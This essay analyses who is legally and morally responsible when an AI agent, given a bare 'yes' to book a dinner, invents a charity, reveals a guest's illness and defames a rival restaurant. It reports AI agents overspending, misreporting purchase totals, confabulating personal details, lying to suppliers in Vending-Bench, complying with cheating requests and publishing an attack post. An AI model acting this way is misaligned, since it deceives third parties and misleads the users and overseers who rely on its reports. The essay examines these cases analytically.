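Courts have had to deal with people who signed thousands of documents without checking them. After the American housing crash of 2008, mortgage companies needed sworn statements, called affidavits, to repossess homes. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute during working hours. In his affidavits, he swore that he had personal knowledge of the facts. When a lawyer for Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine, questioned him under oath in 2010, he admitted that he hadn't checked most of what he swore to.

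The trial court had ruled against Bradbury based on Stephan's affidavit. It set that judgment aside, found that the other side had submitted the affidavit in bad faith, and awarded her some of her legal costs. In *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court upheld the decision. The mortgage company could no longer use Stephan's signature as proof, though the ruling did not cancel her debt.

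Stephan's failure to read mattered because his signature was a claim to have checked. A user who answers "yes" to "Go ahead?" makes no such claim, since people can give permission for things they haven't examined. The careless signature in Maine also counted against the side that produced it, whereas a restaurant user who says "I never looked" is trying to benefit from their own carelessness, and courts are much less sympathetic to that.

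In contract law, a signature usually binds the signer even if they didn't read the document. The classic English case is *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). Miss L'Estrange, a café owner, bought a cigarette machine and signed an order form without reading the small print. The machine didn't work, and the small print took away her right to complain. The court held her to the form because she had signed it and nobody had tricked her. Modern legislation restricts many clauses of that kind, but the rule about signatures still holds in England, and American courts apply a similar one.

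The experiments suggest that the rule rarely achieves one of its purposes, getting people to read, since hardly anyone does even though the law has long held people to what they sign. A better reason for the rule is that the other party can see a signature but not whether the signer was paying attention. If inattention were an excuse, anyone who regretted a contract could claim it, and the other party could seldom prove otherwise. People who read carefully would also be worse off than those who didn't.

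The rule about unread terms depends on a fair opportunity to read them. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had clicked a button to download free software, and the licence terms were further down the page, visible only by scrolling. An American appeals court refused to hold them to an arbitration clause in those terms because a reasonable person wouldn't have known that the terms were there. Someone who gives advance approval has even less opportunity to read what they are approving than Netscape's customers did. Western couldn't have read the figures missing from his blank form either, but the finance company had his signature to rely on.

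Suppose the user wanted 13 March and didn't notice that the question said 14 March. Any assistant would have taken the "yes" as approval of the 14th and booked it, so the AI agent had authority for that date, and the user's failure to read is no defence. But the question didn't mention the €2,000 minimum, so the restaurant can't rely on a rule about unread terms to collect it. It has to show that the permission to arrange a dinner included permission to agree to the minimum.

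## Whether the user could foresee the words and is to blame for them

Even if the user owes the restaurant money, it may be unfair to criticise them for what the AI agent said. Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for an act only if they had some control over it and some knowledge of what they were doing. These two conditions go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. His examples include someone carried away by the wind, who lacks control, and someone who reveals a secret without knowing it was one, who lacks knowledge.

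Ignorance doesn't always excuse, though. Aristotle mentions a law that doubled the penalty for drunken offenders, because they could have stayed sober. Modern philosophers also trace blame back to earlier choices. A driver who falls asleep can't control the car, but may be to blame for setting off exhausted.

An advance approval is an earlier choice of this kind. The user can't stop the AI agent from telling the host that the party is a charity, but they approved the call and could have added conditions. That gave them some control. The harder question is what they knew, or should have known, when they said yes. Blame rarely requires foreseeing the exact sentence, which nobody could have done here. Someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground needn't foresee which child it will bite. Similarly, a user who had good reason to think that this AI agent makes things up to get results could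 be to blame for the charity claim without having imagined it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an AI agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. It draws a rough line between the steps the task requires, which the user can foresee, and the other decisions, some of which the user can't. The paper adds that users will have less of an excuse as the risks become common knowledge. What a user should have foreseen therefore depends partly on how AI agents behave and on how well known the risks were at the time.

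### How AI agents behave when they bargain

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle with one another over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent was told to reject any price above its budget. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller. The rate of buyers going over budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It was 2.73% for OpenAI's o3 and 1.69% for DeepSeek-R1.

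Some models went over budget, but only when the budget was below the retail price, as it would be for a user with €1,200 facing a €2,000 minimum. A user who had typed "nothing over €1,500" could reasonably have expected most of these models to stay within that limit, but not all.

Some agents with generous budgets, by contrast, paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked what they could spend and they revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The seller then made offers near that figure. A price limit can therefore cost the user money if the AI agent repeats it to the host, who may set the price for a party of 20 close to €1,500 after learning that this is their limit.

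In these experiments both sides were software and nobody received any goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real owners and belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then bargained for them on the company's messaging system without going back to anyone for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

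The participants were broadly satisfied, but some of the results would have been hard to foresee. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Another agent, arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, explained a slow reply without being asked, saying that life had been busy with "moving into my new place". Anthropic says details in this conversation were confabulated, and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. The invented move did no harm, but as with the charity claim, the agent made a false statement about the user's side while handling an ordinary request.

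Participants also struggled to tell how well their agents had done. In some runs of the market, Anthropic secretly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. People who can't see that an agent has served them badly will be slow to learn what to expect from it. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, so ordinary users might notice even less.

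AI agents have also exceeded their instructions outside experiments. In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an early agent from OpenAI that used a web browser. As he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to grocery services that held his credit card details and walked away from the computer. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, of which $13.19 was for the eggs and the rest for delivery, fees and a tip. It then told him the total was $19.68.

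Fowler had some control, since he supplied the logins and could have stayed to watch. But he had asked for a search, and OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before it bought anything. OpenAI accepted that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It would be harsh to blame Fowler for anything beyond failing to think about the saved cards. Someone who did the same thing after reading his column would have less of an excuse.

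### What newer models have changed

More capable models seem better at staying within limits. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that these models gained more value for their side and more reliably avoided deals that would leave that side worse off. Providers can also test whether an agent stays within its limits before they release it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for example, records a critical violation whenever an agent offers or accepts a price outside its limit.

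Honesty has not improved as steadily. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, models run a simulated vending-machine business. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". Andon Labs had seen very similar behaviour from Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a preview of Mythos. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception of this kind by Opus 4.8, but that model was worse at negotiating and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had.

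The deception returned with Claude Opus 5. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, a trade summary, the model lied to suppliers about better offers and broke 11 agreements. It also made the most money, with an average final balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026).

An invented rival quote resembles an invented charity, because both are false statements that can bring the price down. The comparison isn't exact, since the models in Vending-Bench were competing for profit and reportedly knew they were in a simulation, whereas the restaurant user only wanted a table. Still, a provider that followed these tests in 2026 could foresee that its AI agent might tell such a lie, while most people who book dinners have never heard of Vending-Bench.

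TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* recommends that companies have a person review an AI agent's claims in supplier negotiations when the risk or value is high enough. Such review is practical by email, but not during a live phone call.

How often someone uses an AI agent also affects what they should expect. If an agent invents something in 2% of its calls, and each call is independent of the others, the chance of at least one invention over 50 calls is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A heavy user who knows the rate can't tell which call will go wrong, but can foresee that at least one probably will. A small business whose agent calls suppliers every day therefore has more reason to add instructions and read the transcripts than a person who uses an agent to book one large dinner a year.

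### What people ask for when they can leave it vague

The charity lie might have got the user a discount, so an observer may wonder whether the user was secretly happy to let the agent lie. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines how people behave when they can profit from a machine's dishonesty. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by falsely reporting sixes.

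When people reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. Others had to hand the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% stayed honest when they had to write rules stating which number the machine should report for each roll, and about 50% when they chose a set of example reports for it to learn from. Only about 15% stayed honest when they just set a goal, on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The figures were similar in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

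Köbis and colleagues think the dial made dishonesty easier because people could bring it about without explicitly asking for it. Their measure may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because they counted every setting short of full accuracy as cheating, and a person who put the dial in the middle may have had no clear idea what the machine would do. But a large minority of those who cheated turned the dial all the way to profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

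In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. By their own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from human assistants. Some only hinted at it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

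Humans and machines differed much more in how often they complied. When the instructions plainly asked for full cheating, human assistants complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time, even though the humans could earn a bonus for complying. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

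A human assistant who is given a hint may well refuse, or at least ask what the person means. These models mostly did neither, so a user who hints to an AI agent has less reason to say they never thought it would act on the hint.

Most of these findings don't apply to a bare "yes", because it contains no hint. Both humans and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. The user who approved "arrange dinner for 20" didn't ask for a low price, let alone one obtained dishonestly, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the user wanted the agent to lie.

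The experiments are more of a problem for the provider. Köbis and colleagues tried several warnings against dishonesty, and the most effective was a flat ban on misreporting the die rolls, added automatically to the end of the user's instructions. They doubt this could work widely, since someone has to write a separate ban for each task. But a booking agent does much the same task every time, so its provider could attach "say nothing untrue about the customer" to every call without users having to think of it.

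### Whom observers blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. In one version, the user told it to hack the accounts. In another, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose how to get it. In the third, the AI chose both the goal and the method. A different group of just over 50 people rated each version on scales from 0 to 100.

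| What the user decided | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI | How far the user could foresee the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 | 81.0 |
| Only the goal | 49.7 | 73.7 | 42.3 |
| Neither | 49.4 | 73.2 | 41.3 |

The restaurant call resembles the middle row, because the user approved the dinner and the AI agent chose to lie. Blame on the user fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, and the foresight ratings also fell, as the knowledge condition would predict.

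Oddly, though, users who hadn't chosen the goal received as much blame as those who had. Participants seem to have given people about 50 points just for being the user. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its safety tests, participants put less blame on the user who had set only the goal, even though this user had left the system unsupervised. They judged that the developer and the AI had caused the losses to about the same degree. An observer who hears only about a user and an AI agent may therefore blame the user for things they would attribute to the provider if it were mentioned.

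If somebody must pay for a harm, any blame people put on the AI has to be shifted to a person or company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI and to divide the fault between the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI itself. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

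One juror assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell even though the AI was its own. The user's share rose noticeably in 48 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. Some of that increase is arithmetic, because the remaining shares have to add up to 100%. After the researchers allowed for this, the user's share still rose in 16 of 95 judgments.

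That is a minority, but it shows how Elish's "moral crumple zone" could arise in a courtroom. A restaurant owner who is furious about the charity lie and learns that the software can't be at fault may instead blame the person whose name is on the booking.

Other experiments suggest that using a machine can protect people from blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people solve puzzles that determined somebody else's pay. They could rely on their own answers or delegate the job to an algorithm or another person, and the person affected could then raise or cut their pay. When the result was bad, people who had relied on themselves received about €0.85 on average, while those who had used an algorithm received €1.30. Delegating to another person made no significant difference (€0.73 against €0.83). The difference for algorithms was barely statistically significant,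 and finding a significant effect for one kind of delegate but not the other is weak evidence that people treat the two differently.

People who take advice seem to get no such protection. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had followed advice to behave selfishly. They held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one (average scores of 35.7 and 37.8). But someone who follows advice still makes the final decision. The restaurant user decided on the call but not on the lie, so they are closer to the people who handed over the job.

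These experiments measure what people think, and people may be wrong. The results still give users reason to expect that the excuse "the AI did it" will work with only some audiences.

### Whether anyone is to blame for the charity claim

People have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what it did. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can do this for a machine that keeps learning and changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so blaming the maker or operator would be unjust. He concluded that society can either stop using such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't fill.

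On Matthias's account, the lie about the charity may be nobody's fault, because the user never imagined it and no engineer wrote it. But his argument is strongest when people have no idea what a machine might do. The provider of an AI agent can run thousands of test calls and learn that it sometimes invents facts, even if nobody can say when. Selling the agent without a safeguard would then be careless. Matthias's conclusion is more convincing for the user, who has run no tests.

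*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also raises the worry that responsibility for AI agents could become too diffuse to matter. It suggests finding ways to hold the AI accountable, or someone associated with it, such as its owner. That would give the restaurant someone to complain to, but it wouldn't show that the owner was to blame.

Others deny that the machine acts alone. Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that people and machines such as self-driving cars act together, and that the humans are the responsible partners because the machine works under their supervision and authority. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together, where the adult is responsible for the robbery even if the child does most of the work.

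*The Start Button Problem* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. When people delegate a task to another person, some responsibility passes to the delegate along with the power to act. Pressing start on an AI system is more like switching on a machine, which can't refuse, so the responsibility stays with humans.

Nyholm's view makes the user responsible for the call, which seems right. It less clearly makes them responsible for the lie, because the restaurant user planned only a dinner, unlike the adult in Nyholm's example, who planned the robbery. If a father sends his daughter to buy bread and she tells the baker that the family is starving, he should put matters right with the baker, but nobody would call him a liar. Nyholm also thinks that the important human partner depends on who can supervise, stop and update the machine. The provider can do more of this than the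 user on a live phone call, so his view could put much of the responsibility for the charity claim on the provider.

The father in this example owes the baker something, even though he did nothing wrong. Bernard Williams discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver should feel something that a bystander need not, and people would think less of him if he shrugged it off. In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), Susan Wolf describes an unnamed virtue, the willingness to accept responsibility for what one's actions lead to, beyond what fault alone would require. David Enoch (2012) adds that people can have a duty to take responsibility for things at the edge of their agency, and can be at fault for refusing.

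This fits the charity claim well. A user who finds out about it should tell the restaurant the truth and give back any discount, but need not confess to lying. The user started the call, and the restaurant believed the claim because it came from someone speaking for the user. The same reasoning applies to the provider, which started many such calls and profits from them. However, this view gives little guidance on what the user deserved before finding out, which is usually what people asking about blame want to know.

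Another approach is to ask what the user's "yes" permitted. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), Tom Dougherty concludes that which actions a person allows by consenting depends on certain evidence about how to interpret what that person said or did. If consent instead covered only what the person had in mind, the restaurant user's "yes" would rule out anything over €60 a head, but the person receiving consent can't read minds.

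The evidence of what the user approved on the restaurant call is mainly the AI agent's question, the user's answer and anything the user had written earlier. As with authority in agency law, that approval covers booking a table but not inventing a charity. A broader "yes" wouldn't have excused the lie, because people can only give up their own claims by consenting. The user can let the agent spend the user's money, but only the restaurant could give up its claim to be told the truth.

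So the agent had no permission to lie, but the user may still be to blame. Suppose a woman lends her car to a friend she knows is drunk, for a trip to the corner shop, and he drives to the coast and hits a cyclist. He went well beyond what she allowed, but she is still to blame for giving him the keys. Dougherty's account is a much better test of whether the user authorised the lie than of whether they were careless.

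### When vagueness makes the user more blameworthy

Most requests are vague, and people usually aren't to blame for that. Someone who says yes to "arrange dinner for 20" is no vaguer than people are with human assistants. Also, the provider supplied the vague wording in this case.

A user is more to blame for being vague if they do it because they suspect the agent will do wrong and would rather not have asked for it. Suppose that last month the same AI agent got the user a discount at another restaurant by posing as a charity, and the user read the transcript. This time the user types, "Get the price down, I don't need to know how," and then says yes to the call. Neither message mentions lying, just as the dial in the experiment had no setting marked "cheat". But this is nearly as bad as asking for the lie, because the user knows the agent will probably lie, could prevent it with one short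 sentence, and stands to gain from saying nothing.

Carro and Lagnado relate their findings to Mark Alicke's theory that people judge blame partly by whether someone wanted and anticipated the result. A user who hopes the agent will lie has done both, even though they never see the words. The theory also helps to distinguish the charity claim from the poisoning story. A discount gives the user a motive to keep quiet about the charity claim, but a diner is unlikely to stay vague in the hope that the agent will defame the restaurant next door.

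A calculated "yes" looks the same on the screen as an innocent one, so an observer has to rely on other evidence, such as earlier transcripts, a remark about not wanting to know, or a user's deletion of the line "be honest" from the agent's standing instructions. Without such evidence, the fair assumption is that the user simply wanted a table.

Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that help people claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions. A booking agent with a "negotiate hard" setting is such a design if the company doesn't explain whether hard bargaining includes bluffing. If a user suspects that it does and chooses the setting anyway, the user and the company both deserve some of the blame for what the agent then says.

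## Promises compared with falsehoods, insults and disclosures

If the AI agent's acceptance binds the user, the restaurant can collect its €500 deposit without showing that the user was dishonest or careless. The agent also told the host that the group was a charity, that one guest was ill and that a rival had poisoned its customers, but none of these statements was a promise. Anyone seeking compensation for such statements usually has to prove some kind of fault, and how much depends on what the agent said.

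### The charity claim

A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to make a contract. It is fraudulent if the speaker knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, negligent if the speaker believed it without taking reasonable care to check, and innocent if the speaker had good grounds for believing it.

These definitions assume that the same person makes a statement and holds the belief about it. On the restaurant call, the user knew that the group was not a charity but did not know that anyone was claiming it was. The AI agent made the claim, but in law a program has no mind that could be dishonest. A court that combined the user's knowledge with the agent's words to find fraud would be doing what English judges refused to do with two human beings in a dispute about a bungalow.

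In *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), the Armstrongs had bought a building for £2,400 after an estate agent, Skinner, told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks soon appeared. The building had already subsided four times, and an expert said it was not fit security for a loan. The seller, Strain, knew facts that made Skinner's claim untrue, but did not know that Skinner was making it. Skinner did not know those facts. The couple argued that a principal and his agent are one person in law, so the two men had committed fraud between them. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and agreed with the trial judge, Devlin, who had written that two innocent minds don't combine into a dishonest one.

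Strictly, the rule is about two innocent people, and software is neither innocent nor guilty. But if the minds of two innocent people don't together amount to a dishonest one, it is hard to see how the mind of one innocent person and a program could.

The result oddly favors people who use software over people who employ human assistants. A human assistant who invented a charity to get a discount would be lying, and an employer can be liable for fraud that an employee commits while doing the job. When an AI agent makes the call, the host hears the same words and loses the same money, but nobody has committed fraud.

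The rule doesn't protect a principal who deliberately keeps the facts from an agent, hoping the agent will say something false, because that principal is committing fraud. A court could take the same view of a user who had read in an old transcript that their AI agent poses as a charity, and then told it to get the price down and not to tell them how.

A Court of Appeal decision from a year earlier prevented the Armstrongs from suing for carelessness, but English law has since changed. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement led to a contract must pay for the resulting loss unless they prove that they reasonably believed the statement. The restaurant user can't prove that, because they knew all along that the group wasn't a charity. So the user may be liable in England if a court treats the agent's statement as the user's own. To support that, the restaurant would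 argue that anyone who books a table normally has the power to say who is coming.

Elsewhere the restaurant may have to prove that the user was careless, which depends mostly on what the user knew about the AI agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is liable only for methods they controlled or knowingly approved. The paper applies this to Heyneman's sponsorship in Davos and concludes that a general request to arrange meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment. The developer may be liable instead if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or further confirmation. By the same reasoning, the diner isn't liable for the charity claim either. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the user, because the restaurant could sue a contractor but can't sue an AI agent.

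Cancelling is a simpler remedy if the restaurant finds out in time. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), an English court let a solicitor out of a purchase because the seller had overstated the income of his practice, even though the buyer could have checked the papers and no one had proved fraud. American courts also generally allow a party to cancel over an innocent misstatement if it mattered to the deal. If the host took 15% off because she thought she was helping a charity, the misstatement mattered. The user's "yes" doesn't change this, because the restaurant can cancel a bargain that rests on a falsehood without accusing the user of anything.

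After 14 March the guests can't give the dinner back. The restaurant would then be seeking money, perhaps the €300 it took off a €2,000 bill, and would probably have to argue about fault again.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

The best-known case about a machine's false statement began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site wrongly said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, though its answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought tickets there and back, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada offered only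 a $200 coupon.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt claimed $880 from the airline at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. The tribunal member found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page, since a customer has no way of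 knowing which part of a website to trust. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision is well known, but it binds no other court, and Air Canada never explained why it thought it wasn't liable, so the tribunal had little to refute. A more senior court has since reached a similar result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a May 2026 judgment by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, about a cosmetic-treatment business whose chatbot had called its two managing directors specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal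 to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The separate-entity argument could succeed if legislators created such entities. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials announced a plan in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Unlike a chatbot, such a firm could presumably own money and lose a lawsuit.

Under Utah's 2024 AI law, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection rules can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. Like California's ban on blaming the AI, this removes a defense but doesn't create new grounds for liability. It is also of little use against the restaurant user, because most of the consumer protection rules govern people who sell to consumers, and this user is a buyer.

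### Why a diner is not an airline

These cases support only limited conclusions. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's note on the Hamm judgment, explains that the court attributed the chatbot's answers to its "user" as the user's own conduct. The "user" in Hamm was the company that had put the chatbot on its website, so the judgment does not directly support the strict view of the restaurant call.

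Air Canada chose its chatbot and could test it on the questions that customers ask. It had also written the fare policy that the chatbot got wrong, so Moffatt had good reason to expect the airline's own website to describe the policy correctly. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that a company that won't stand by what its human or AI agents tell people doesn't deserve customers' time or money. That argument is convincing for an airline, but less so for a diner who has rented somebody else's software for an evening, can't inspect it, and isn't in the business of giving information to restaurants.

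The diner knew better than anyone whether the group was a charity, which counts against them, whereas the employees who built Air Canada's chatbot may never have read the bereavement policy. But the diner could correct the charity claim only after learning that the agent had made it, and their first chance to learn that was the transcript, if there was one. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answers on any day of the year. A company whose AI agent calls its suppliers every morning is much closer to Air Canada's position than to the diner's.

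### The poisoning story

Someone who sues for defamation in the United States must show a false and damaging statement of fact, its publication, fault and harm. "Publication" means telling anyone other than the victim, so telling a single host is enough. If the statement was spoken, the victim must often prove a financial loss to get damages, but the common law makes an exception for words that attack someone's business, and that exception would surely cover a story about poisoned customers.

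Courts still have to decide who publishes the words of an AI system. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* lists the system's owner, its developer and whoever deployed it as candidates. Older law gives a private user some protection. Under the usual American definition, people publish a statement only if they communicate it intentionally or carelessly. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), an English judge held that a publisher must be knowingly involved in publishing the relevant words, and dismissed claims against internet companies that had merely carried them. The diner did more than carry a message, since the call depended on the "yes", but knew only that there would be a call.

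*The AI Criminal Mastermind* is harder on users. It suggests that someone who tells an AI agent to send an email might be responsible if the email is defamatory, because they can foresee that the agent will write one. But a person can expect an email without expecting it to be defamatory. How foreseeable defamation is depends on the task. An agent asked to complain about a former landlord will probably accuse the landlord of something, so the user should want to see the draft. A user who asks an agent to book a dinner has little reason to expect it to mention the restaurant next door.

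How much fault the rival must prove depends on whether it is a public or private figure. The law professor Eugene Volokh explains on Lawfare that public figures must show the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, while negligence may be enough for private figures who can prove a loss. A neighbourhood restaurant is probably a private figure, so the dispute would be about whether the user was careless. In England, someone who counts as a publisher can be liable without any fault, but a business must also show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss. A remark to one host will rarely cause that much loss.

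A real case from early 2026 was similar to the one-word approval. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. His account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously. The operator's usual messages were five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said that nobody had told the agent to attack anyone, that they hadn't read the post before it went up, and that they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

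The volunteer thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an AI. He thinks it more likely than not that carelessness or a gradual change in the agent's own instructions led to the attack. Nobody can check the operator's account, but even if it is true, this operator was more careless than the diner. The operator had given the agent a blog, let it run on instructions that included "Don't stand down", and told it to stop asking. The diner approved one call about one dinner, and would have had to ignore similar warnings to be equally at fault.

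### What courts had decided by late 2026

Nearly all lawsuits over AI-generated defamation are against the companies that run the models. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host about whom ChatGPT had generated a false accusation. The court had reviewed the evidence, which included the warnings ChatGPT showed its users. Nothing in the evidence suggested that anyone at OpenAI knew this answer would probably be false.

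The conservative activist Robby Starbuck's case against Google is at an earlier stage. He alleges that between August and October 2025 Google's AI products produced 22 false statements about him, including that he had committed sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She held only that his claims could conceivably succeed if he proved what he alleged, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed him. The Georgia court had considered warnings to users, but she couldn't, because nothing before her showed the wording of Google's warnings or who had seen them.

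Starbuck accepts for now that he is a public figure, so he will have to prove that the responsible people inside Google knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. He says he wrote to Google's lawyers before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the same reasoning applied to private users, a diner who had already complained to the provider about invented stories would be easier to sue than one who had noticed nothing. The Georgia case would also help the diner less than it helped OpenAI, because a host on the telephone gets no warning that the caller may be making things up.

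In another American case, the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google over a false claim in an AI-written search summary that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company wants more than $100 million for the money it says it lost. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's own courts in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

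German courts have moved faster. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop associating a publishing house with subscription scams in its search summaries. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) explains that the court treated Google as the author because the summary contained claims that appeared on none of the pages it cited. The court also rejected the defence that readers should have checked. Google is set to appeal, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

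The publishing house in Munich had asked for an order to stop, which a claimant can generally get under German law without proving fault. Such an order would do the rival restaurant little good once the call was over. To get damages, the restaurant would normally have to show that somebody was at least careless. None of these courts had to decide what a private person owes when their own AI agent defames someone. They held Google responsible because it controlled the system, and that reasoning supports holding the provider responsible.

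### The guest's illness

Truth is usually a defence to defamation, but it doesn't help someone who has revealed a private fact. The guest may really be ill, and may not have wanted the restaurant to know.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives health data special protection, but it doesn't apply to a private person's "purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice of the EU limited this exemption in 2003. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer at a Swedish church, wrote on her web page that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. The court held that this was health data and that the exemption didn't cover the page, because anyone on the internet could read it. A remark to one host about a guest at a birthday dinner is much more likely to be exempt. If the dinner is a work event for 20 colleagues, the exemption doesn't apply, and the user or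 their employer would need a legal ground for sharing the information, such as the guest's explicit consent.

The exemption protects only the user. Under the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to companies that supply the means of processing personal data for household purposes. A provider whose AI agent tells restaurants about people's illnesses may therefore have to answer to a regulator even if its customer doesn't.

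The user may still be liable under other laws. In England, the guest could sue for misuse of private information if they reasonably expected the fact to stay private and nothing outweighed that expectation. A court decided in 2021 that this claim requires a positive act by the defendant, so failing to keep data safe isn't enough. The AI agent's remark was a positive act, so the dispute would again be about whether it was the user's. American law is less helpful to the guest. The main claim for revealing private facts generally requires publicity, and telling one host doesn't meet that requirement. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds hospitals and insurers but not friends.

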